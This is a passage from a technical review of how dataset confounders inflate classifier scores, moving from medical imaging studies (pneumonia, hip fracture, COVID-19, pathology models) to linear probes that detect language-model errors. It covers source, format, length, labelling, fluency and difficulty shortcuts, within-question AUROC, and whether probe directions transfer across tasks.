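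So most of the fall to 0.815 occurred because the starting score was inflated. The network trained on both hospitals was no worse in Indiana than the other two networks, and may have been better. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so its score there is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885. The network trained only on Mount Sinai also scored higher on the mixture than on either hospital alone. Mixing sources in the test data can therefore inflate a score even if all the training data came from one source.

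Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

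### What knowing the source is worth

It is possible to calculate how far this shortcut alone can take a classifier. Suppose a classifier ignores the disease and gives every image from the high-prevalence source the same high score and every other image the same low score. Let *a* be the share of all positives that come from the high-prevalence source, and *b* the share of all negatives that come from it. Now draw one positive and one negative at random:

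- With probability a(1 − b), the positive comes from the high-prevalence source and the negative from the other, so the classifier ranks them correctly.
- With probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), both come from the same source. Their scores tie, which counts as half.
- With probability (1 − a)b, the sources are the other way round and the classifier ranks the pair wrongly.

Adding these up gives:

AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

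Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images from the two large hospitals, so *a* is 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, so *b* is 0.201. The formula gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran this classifier on their test images and got 0.861. The small difference arises because pneumonia was slightly more common in Mount Sinai's test images, at about 36%.

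The same calculation works for a probe. If two datasets of 1,000 answers each have error rates of 60% and 20%, the first contains 600 of the 800 wrong answers (*a* = 0.75) and 400 of the 1,200 right answers (*b* = 0.33). A probe that only distinguishes the two datasets has an AUROC of about 0.71 across them, even though it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

If the probe also ranks answers within each dataset with an AUROC of 0.60, and scores every answer in the first dataset above every answer in the second, its pooled AUROC rises to 0.75. Someone who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate the probe. So error rates can affect AUROC when a test pools several datasets, although they don't within a single dataset.

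A classifier can also identify an image's source perfectly and gain almost nothing from it. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different makers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. But more than nine tenths of the images came from the wards, so *a* and *b* are nearly equal and the formula gives only 0.51. The danger of a confounder depends on how strongly it is associated with the label as well as how easy it is to detect.

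### Moving the cases from one hospital to the other

The hospitals differ in many ways besides prevalence, so the first comparison can't prove that prevalence caused the inflated score. Zech and colleagues therefore built five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, with equal prevalence in men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed. The source-only column is calculated from the formula above, and the other columns are measured AUROCs.

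| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Source alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal and external scores were almost the same when prevalence was equal. As the imbalance grew, the internal score rose and the external score, from Indiana, tended to fall. This happened whichever hospital had more cases, so the effect can't come from something peculiar to Mount Sinai's patients.

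The rise in the internal scores is better established than the fall in Indiana, where the 95% intervals for the balanced cohort and the most lopsided ones overlap. Less varied training examples of pneumonia could also have contributed to the fall, because nearly all the pneumonia cases in the lopsided cohorts come from one hospital. But this would not easily explain such a large rise in the internal scores.

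Labels complicate any comparison between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was looser than the practice at the other two sites. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) starts from an informal test of an NIH-trained model on Spanish images. The model's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) but rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for pneumonia, and there was some dispute about the labels. A hospital shortcut alone would not explain the improvement. A probe's score can likewise change between datasets simply because they define an error differently.

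### Hip fractures and the machines that photographed them

Zech and colleagues changed the training data to expose the shortcut. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) kept the classifier fixed and changed the test instead.

One hip-fracture classifier was nearly a probe. It was a logistic regression fitted to activations from a network that had learned to recognise objects in everyday photographs. For each of 23,557 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, 2,048 activations were compressed to ten numbers, which the regression used to predict whether the image showed a fracture. About 3% did, and the classifier's AUROC was 0.78.

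The same image features also predicted every other variable that Badgeley and colleagues tried, five about the patient and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case. The features identified the scanner model almost perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00 after rounding) and predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. A logistic regression using only the hospital variables known when the technician took the image predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image to those variables did not improve the prediction.

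To find out what the image classifier relied on, the researchers kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and chose about the same number of images without fractures in several ways:

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
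| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last test, the classifier did no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex, as some earlier studies had done, would not have revealed the problem.

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the classifier's predictions came mainly from the matched variables. The evidence is strong, but this classifier's reliance on them was easy to detect. Its network had never been trained on radiographs, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers the logistic regression received. The regression may therefore have had very little information about fractures. The same could happen to a probe if someone compresses activations to their largest sources of variation before fitting it, since those may describe the format of the text and leave out signs of error.

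A second hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues built in Australia, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.99 on both a random test set and a matched one. Their dataset had twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and more careful labels, and their system cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. Any of these could explain the difference.

The Australian records contained fewer variables to match on, so this test was easier to pass. Still, by the source-only formula, a hidden confounder that is either present or absent could reach 0.99 alone only if *a* − *b* were 0.98. It would have to appear in, say, 99% of the fracture images and 1% of the others.

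### How to draw a matched test

A matched test is a test set in which positives and negatives are balanced on the known confounders. For each fracture image, Badgeley and colleagues chose the closest image without a fracture that they had not already used. They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which averages the differences between two images across all the variables. For a numeric variable, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the variable's range in the data. For a categorical variable, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't.

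Suppose we want to match a 40-token wrong answer from a multiple-choice dataset, and answer lengths in the test data span 200 tokens. One right answer from the same dataset has the same format and 60 tokens, so its distance is (20/200 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.03. Another right answer from that dataset has 40 tokens but is open-ended, so its distance is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.33, which makes the first a better match. Once every wrong answer has a partner from the same dataset, *a* equals *b* and knowing the dataset gives an AUROC of 0.5, so any score above that must come from something else. Kirin's comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question is a very strict version of this test.

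Matching balances only recorded factors, and the records may be wrong. Chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, are a common confounder for that diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a frozen chest X-ray model and compared images with and without drains. Another classifier supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images themselves, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but matching on labels like these would leave some confounding.

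Even with correct records, the closest match is seldom identical, so small differences remain. Matched sets are also small, which makes estimates imprecise. The 207 fractures produced an interval 0.12 wide, and a probe tested on a model that rarely makes mistakes would have the same problem. Half the items in a matched set are positive by design, so the set can't be used to estimate what share of alarms would be false in normal use.

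The variables to match on need to be chosen carefully, because matching can also remove useful information. A difficult question is a good reason to suspect an error, just as a recent fall is a good reason to suspect a fracture. An overseer with no other way to judge difficulty might find a probe that detects it useful. But an overseer who already knows the difficulty can end up counting it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together, a small loss that the doctor would have no way of knowing about.

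### COVID-19 and the worst case

In the source-only formula, the shortcut is most useful when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so that every positive comes from one source and every negative from the other. Recognising the source then gives an AUROC of 1.0. In 2020, researchers rushing to detect COVID-19 built several training sets almost exactly like this. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), and they rebuilt such a dataset to see what a network would learn.

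DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on each of two radiograph datasets and tested them on both. The first dataset combined 112,120 NIH radiographs, all from before the pandemic, with 408 images that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. The second was meant to be fairer, with positives and negatives both from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different hospitals and years. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on test images from that dataset but 0.76 on the other. For networks trained on the second, the AUROC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Measured from chance at 0.5, the networks lost about half of their performance in the first case and 60% in the second.

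The researchers then tested two other explanations for the gap. Complex networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, so the researchers also fitted a logistic regression to 1,024 activations from a frozen image network. The gap was no smaller, which suggests that even a linear probe can learn a confounder. The external positives might also have included infected patients with healthy-looking lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

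The researchers' most direct evidence came from swapping the left-or-right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative radiograph. For the negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The positive image's probability stayed at almost 99% after the marker swap, so the network did not rely only on the marker. A probe researcher could run a similar experiment by changing a prompt's format while keeping the question and answer the same.

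DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. Networks could still identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either correlates with the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a classifier that relies on it will pass the test. For example, hospitals everywhere use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier that detects drains may transfer well, but it will miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Similarly, a probe might learn to detect that a model has begun to correct itself. It could do well on many datasets and still miss the errors that the model never starts to correct, which an overseer most needs to find.

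Researchers can detect some confounders before they train a disease classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether they can separate positive images from negative ones. It reports that they could in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. A text baseline provides a similar check for probes.

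### What large pretrained models store

The closest medical parallel to a language model is the pathology foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of microscope images, whose activations are used as inputs to many smaller classifiers. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. A logistic regression on the activations of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different ways, and these differences affect the activations.

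Activations can contain information about the centre without a cancer classifier using it. To test whether a classifier did, de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar activations. They then looked at the neighbours that caused each mistake. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is strong evidence that a nearest-neighbour classifier is influenced by the centre, but such a classifier can't learn to ignore parts of the activations. A logistic regression can learn to give low weight to directions that identify the centre if they don't help predict cancer type in its training data.

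Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models in which a patch's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type more often than its medical centre. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) suggests that the training method is partly to blame. Most of these models learn by self-supervision, from images without diagnostic labels, which tends to capture differences between images whether or not they matter to a doctor. Language models also begin with self-supervision, by predicting the next token, and to do that well they have to represent a text's source, style and format. A probe that reads their activations will probably pick up this information too.

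## What probes pick up besides errors

The way researchers collect questions, write answers and assign labels can leave clues that correlate with errors, and a probe can learn to detect these clues instead of the errors themselves. The best documented clues are answer text in the prompt, task format, answer length, labelling method, fluency and question difficulty.

### Answers written in advance

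An error probe should read a model's activations while the model answers. Many benchmarks instead give the model a right and a wrong answer to each question, both written in advance, to read. This saves the work of labelling, but if the wrong answers differ from the right ones in style or wording, a probe can score well by detecting that difference.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested how far this explains reported progress in detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. They compared 22 detectors on six datasets. HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and Legal put ready-made answers in the prompt, while RAGTruth and HaluBench contain answers that a model wrote freely. The study covers 12 models, but all 22 detectors ran only on Llama 3.3 70B. The other 11 models ran a handful of detectors on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. These are some of the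 AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Model's verdict on its answer | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

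DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, a logistic regression on the differences between a model's average activations at four layers. Activation variance measures how much the activations vary when the model answers the same question ten times.

The text similarity score uses no activations:

s = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with less weight on common words. The cosine of two such lists is 1 when the texts have the same mix of words and 0 when they share no words. Because this score reaches 0.98 on HaluEval, Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that any detector with a similar score on that dataset has picked up phrasing rather than error.

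The 0.98 doesn't show that wording alone gives the errors away, because the score uses the reference answer, which a detector in use wouldn't have. If the right answer in each pair is the reference itself, its similarity to the reference is exactly 1, and any wrong answer made of different words, such as "New Haven" instead of "Hartford", scores lower. The score therefore shows that right and wrong answers contain different words, which is true of almost any dataset. To show that wording alone is enough, a text baseline would have to see only the question and one answer. The score is still somewhat relevant, because *PARALLAX* describes these prompts as containing both answers, so the model's activations may reflect a comparison between them.

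A second run of HaluEval provides better evidence. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in the original run, so the errors came from a different source, and the model's own mistakes may also be harder to spot. Whatever the reason for the fall, 0.96 was a poor guide to how well DRIFT detects the model's own errors.

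The ready-made answers did not help every detector. Sixteen of the 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.69 on HaluEval, including Azaria and Mitchell's probe. That probe reads a single token, while DRIFT averages over the whole answer, and averaging may make a difference in wording easier to detect.

The results on freely written answers are mixed. On HaluBench, DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's probe both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models, far above most detectors that need no labels. But HaluBench contains some text clues, with a similarity score of 0.77, although a figure in the paper shows about 0.50. It also mixes several subject areas, so part of the probes' score could come from recognising the subject.

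On RAGTruth, where the model answers from documents supplied to it, the paper states that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57. In its results table, 19 of the 21 detectors with a score fall in that range, and the exceptions are activation variance at 0.78 and a detector called PRISM at 0.39. The test set has at most 500 answers, so a useless detector would often score anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, and most of these results are indistinguishable from chance. The 0.78 would be the study's most interesting result if it is right, but the text never discusses it. Other figures also conflict, with DRIFT scoring 0.55 on MedHallu in one table and 0.89 in another.

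Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. Only two of the 30 transfers scored above 0.60. Three of the probes tested on HaluBench scored between 0.31 and 0.35, which means their signals were reversed.

### Task format

Researchers usually vary training data by combining datasets that differ in layout, number of options and typical answer length. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines how these differences affect a probe. The probe in the paper predicts a type of reasoning, but an error probe can also detect a dataset's format instead of its intended target.

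They gave Qwen3-14B 750 tasks, 250 from each of three datasets meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. But each type came from a single dataset, so the probe might only have recognised the dataset. The researchers ran four controls:

1. Predict the source. A probe trained to name the dataset also scored 100%. It could hardly have done otherwise, because the two sets of labels are identical.
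2. Use only the option count. The abduction tasks have two options and the rest have four. A classifier given nothing but this number scored 33.3%, which the paper reads as a sign that the number is easy to exploit. But 33.3% is chance. A working classifier would get every abduction task and half of the others right, or 66.7%, so something probably went wrong in this control.
3. Restrict the test to one format. On the two datasets with four options, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The option count is therefore not the only clue, and differences in vocabulary and subject remain.
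4. Residualise, which means estimating the part of each activation that known properties predict and subtracting it.

For the last control, Sahoo and colleagues describe each task by a list *f* containing its dataset, its option count and the length of the model's response. They then fit a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients:

ĥ = W·f + c

r = h − ĥ

The fitted *W* and *c* minimise the sum of ‖h − ĥ‖² over all tasks, plus λ‖W‖². The residual *r* is what remains of the activation after subtracting *ĥ*. Accuracy fell from perfect to chance, about 33.5%, when a probe was trained on the residuals.

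This result was nearly unavoidable. Because *f* includes the dataset, ĥ is roughly the average activation for that dataset, so after the subtraction every dataset has an average near zero. When equally large groups have the same average, the best weights for a logistic regression are all zero. The same subtraction would also have removed any real trace of reasoning type, as the paper concedes. The experiment shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning modes, but it doesn't show that the model lacks them.

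Residualisation suits error probes better, because each dataset contains both right and wrong answers. Subtracting a dataset's average then removes the clue to the source and keeps the differences within the dataset. However, it also removes error signals that happen to vary with format, and it removes only linear traces. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for multiple-choice questions, but is +1 for half of open questions and −1 for the other half. Its average is 0 in both formats, so residualising leaves it unchanged, yet a probe that can square the number identifies the format perfectly. A small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's could use that trace, though a linear probe could not.

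Recognising format alone could help an error probe on the same 750 tasks. Qwen3-14B got 26.8% of the deduction tasks wrong, 8.8% of the abduction tasks and 6.4% of the induction tasks. Extending the source-only calculation from the hospital studies to these three sources gives an AUROC of 0.69 for a probe that recognised only which dataset a task came from.

Format also matters when the questions stay the same. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave two models two sets of multiple-choice questions with different instructions. The models were no less accurate when asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer, but probes generally separated right from wrong answers less well than when the models answered directly. A probe may therefore perform worse if the prompt template changes between training and use, even if the subject of the questions does not.

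### Answer length and the labelling method

Answer length often becomes a clue through the labels. Many studies mark an answer as wrong if it overlaps too little with the reference, using a measure called ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, then combines precision (the share of the answer's words in that sequence) and recall (the share of the reference's words) into one score:

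F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A common rule counts an answer as wrong if its F1 is below 0.3. If the reference is "Hartford" and the model answers "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29 and the rule marks a correct answer as wrong. On questions with short references, the "wrong" label therefore partly reflects answer length, and any probe that responds to length looks like an error detector.

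*The Illusion of Progress* found that simple statistics about answer length matched or beat some elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning. It also found that people agreed with 40% of the errors marked by ROUGE and 74% of those marked by a language-model judge, though the researchers had chosen the sample to include many cases where the two methods disagreed.

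Replacing ROUGE labels with a judge's labels sharply lowered some detectors' scores but raised others. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the score of a detector based on perplexity (how low a probability the model gave its own words) rose from 0.733 to 0.789. Better labels can move a score either way because they remove both any advantage the detector got from the labelling rule and noise that hid its real ability to detect errors.

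Srey and colleagues trained probes on three question-answering datasets using labels from ROUGE, from an automatic measure of factual consistency, and from a language-model judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. If the test labels came from the same judge, as is the default in that study, this may be partly because the same method labeled the training and test data. Any advantage from this match would disappear if the probe's users defined errors differently.

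Both confounders are easy to check. For length, a researcher can train a classifier on token count alone to measure how well length predicts errors, and test the probe on right and wrong answers matched for length. For the labels, they can score the same probe against a second labelling method and read a sample of the answers where the two methods disagree.

### Fluency

A false sentence is often an odd one. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in random values, which produced sentences like "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". A language model finds such a sentence surprising whether or not it represents truth in any deeper way. Perplexity measures the surprise:

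perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

The sum runs over the *N* tokens of the text, and p(token) is the model's probability for each one. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. When false training sentences have higher perplexity than true ones, a probe can learn to detect high perplexity instead of falsehood, and will miss false statements that sound natural. A model's own errors tend to sound natural because the model wrote them by choosing likely words.

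Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, rebuilt the dataset to remove this clue. For each true sentence, they swapped in every alternative value in the data and measured each version's perplexity. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the 10% least surprising, reasoning that the model probably didn't know the others. For the remaining facts, they chose false versions whose perplexity was at most about 10% above the true version's, favouring the lowest. The false sentences often ended up less surprising than the true ones.

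The researchers closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's 83% accuracy with Llama 2 7B, then tested the same kind of probe on the new sentences. It scored 74% when trained on the original data and 77% when trained on the new data. For the other model, OPT-6.7B, accuracy fell from 71% to 65%.

The probe for Llama 2 kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, so how surprising a sentence is can explain only a minority of what the probe had learned. Even that share may be too high, because plausible falsehoods are also closer to the truth than random ones, which would make the new sentences harder even for a probe that detected truth. The new sets are also small, with only 116 sentences about animals for Llama 2.

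Servedio and colleagues then tested probes on answers the models had written themselves. They put each TriviaQA question to a model ten times, kept the questions it got right about half the time, and had GPT-4o mini label the answers. Probes trained and tested on these answers, with a different quiz website held out each time, were only 58% to 59% accurate at the best layer. They suggest that trivia facts are more nuanced than the template sentences. The selection of questions may also explain the low accuracy, because a probe gains nothing from recognising which questions are hard if the model gets every question right about half the time.

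### Scores across questions and within one question

Difficulty is the hardest of these confounders to remove because it is a property of the questions themselves. Some apparent difficulty comes from the dataset's list of accepted answers. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that when this list is incomplete, some correct answers are labelled as hallucinations, and a probe can learn to recognise the subjects where this happens.

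Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a small example. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a probe detects only which task is hard. It gives every attempt at the hard task a p(error) of 0.9 and every attempt at the easy task 0.1. Comparing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs:

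| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Credit for correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 90, so the pooled AUROC, which uses all the pairs, is 0.90. The within-question AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. The two scores are tied in every one of those pairs, so the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.50. This is the same shortcut as in the pneumonia study, with questions in place of hospitals.

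Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a formula:

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. It is 0.18 in the example, but it shrinks quickly as a dataset grows. In two of the agent benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyse, fewer than 0.07% of the pairs compare attempts at the same task. With only one answer per question, as in most of the experiments described so far, λ is 0 and the pooled AUROC includes no within-question comparisons.

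The gap can be large in practice. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured how well a score based on a model's logits separates right from wrong reasoning. The result was 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. The pooled figure was 0.799, close to the first, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. Pooling over datasets of unequal difficulty can also reverse the ranking of two methods, according to *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026).

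Bulut ran the same comparison on a trained probe. He rebuilt a published experiment in which a probe reads the first four tokens of a model's reasoning and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. His data held 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 mathematics problems. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496. A score based only on how often the model solved the problem on its other attempts reached 0.981 on the pooled data.

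Four tokens is very early, so this result can't show that a probe reading a finished answer would also fail. But the probe did no better at comparing attempts at the same problem at any position up to 512 tokens. Bulut also trained a new probe on the differences between these attempts. It scored 0.556 at best, and most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found much the same in coding agents. They probed the activations of two models after one, three, five and ten steps of a task, and the average within-task AUROCs were near chance, at 0.509 and 0.513. For one of the models, the data ruled out an average above about 0.55. The activations contained plenty of other information, including the software project and almost exactly how long the run had become. A baseline using only the length so far beat the best probe in pooled AUROC at every step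 tested, but was also at chance within a task.

Signs of failure become clearer later in a run. In the same two models, features of the agent's visible behaviour reached a within-task AUROC of 0.656 once the run was complete. On another benchmark with 17 models, predictions from visible behaviour worked best for the weakest model (0.832) and were no better than chance for the two strongest (0.444 and 0.490). Nobody has shown that this pattern holds for activation probes, but if it does, within-question tests on small models will overstate how well probes work on the models that most need oversight.

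A within-question test, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question, controls for difficulty but not for other confounders. In the second dataset Kirin tested this way, the right answer took longer to reach its conclusion in 78% of the 237 pairs, so his probe may have detected that the model was about to answer hastily. In two of Bulut's three exceptional problems, the failed attempts were also four to six times shorter than the successful ones.

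### When difficulty is a useful signal

It seems odd to call difficulty a confounder, since models do make more mistakes on hard questions.

An overseer who used the probe to choose which ten of the 20 attempts at the two programming tasks to check would check the ten at the hard task and catch nine of the ten failures. Choosing at random would catch five on average. The probe is excellent for deciding which questions deserve attention, and pooled AUROC is a fair measure of how well it does this as long as the test has the same mix of questions as the intended use.

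If the overseer must accept one of the ten attempts at the hard task, the probe can't help, because all ten score 0.9. A random choice is right one time in ten. Likewise, when a flagged model tries again, its new answer gets the same score as the old one, so the overseer can't tell from the score whether it is better.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both uses by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Trying the tasks in turn solved 53 of them. Ranking the tasks by another model's success rate and their token use solved 167, close to the 173 solved with perfect knowledge of the success rates. In a separate test, they used a monitor of the agent's behaviour to stop runs that seemed to be failing, but adding it to a good choice of tasks brought no gain at any budget. Early monitors reached a within-task AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, far below the 0.84 to 0.93 they estimate a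 monitor would need after five steps to be worth using. The exact thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget.

Even when difficulty is the right thing to detect, an overseer may be able to detect it without activations, using the wording of a question or the model's record on similar questions. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on reasoning traces scored 0.81 and a text baseline scored 0.78.

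A probe that relies on difficulty also gives false reassurance about easy questions. In the example, the one failure at the easy task has a score of 0.1 and the one success at the hard task has a score of 0.9, so the overseer would check the success before the failure.

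## Why a direction learned on one task can miss on another

Even if a researcher removes every confounder from the training data, a probe could still fail on a second task because errors there may appear differently in the activations. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

### Directions and right angles

A linear probe's weights *w* define a direction, and the usual measure of how alike two probes are is the cosine of the angle between their directions:

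cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of *w*. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). Moving an activation along a direction orthogonal to *w* doesn't change the probe's score.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Trivia errors raise the first by 2 on average, and arithmetic errors raise only the second. A probe trained on trivia will have weights close to (1, 0). On arithmetic, it gives right and wrong answers the same average score, so its AUROC is about 0.5, even though its training data were clean.

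Let δ be the average activation for wrong answers in the new task minus the average for right answers. If *w* is the probe's direction, the gap between its average scores for wrong and right answers is *w*·δ. The gap is zero when *w* is orthogonal to δ, and when *w*·δ is negative, the probe scores right answers higher on average than wrong ones.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and in so many dimensions almost any two directions are nearly orthogonal. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) puts the average absolute cosine between two random directions at about 0.013 in roughly 4,000 dimensions, so even a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance.

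### The case for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that models represent correctness differently for each kind of task. They trained logistic regression probes on three small models' answers to seven datasets: three sets of general questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic problems (SVAMP) and harder word problems (GSM8K). A language model judged whether each answer was correct. The probes transferred among the three general sets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on the dataset they were trained on, much as Orgad and colleagues had found.

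The new evidence compares the directions that probes learned on different datasets. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, were above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe transferred, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 nearly orthogonal, but that is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees.

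They also trained sparse probes, penalizing the sum of the absolute weights to push most weights to exactly zero. These did as well as ordinary probes on their own tasks, but most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of their supports, the numbers in the activation that keep a nonzero weight.

Two probes with disjoint supports can still detect the same thing. Suppose two numbers in the activation always rise and fall together. The sparsity penalty lets a probe keep either one, so probes trained on two tasks may keep different ones. Their supports are then disjoint and their cosine is 0, but both probes give each answer the same score. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a similar result in Gemma 3 4B, where no single neuron was in the sparse sets for all three question datasets, but the sparse probes transferred with some success between every pair. *Do Hallucination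 Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that such detectors do fail across domains, but its results could not show whether the cause was different mechanisms of error or differences in how well the model's confidence is calibrated.

Azizian and colleagues' experiments with mixtures are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on any measure of angle:

- They trained one probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially in every domain.
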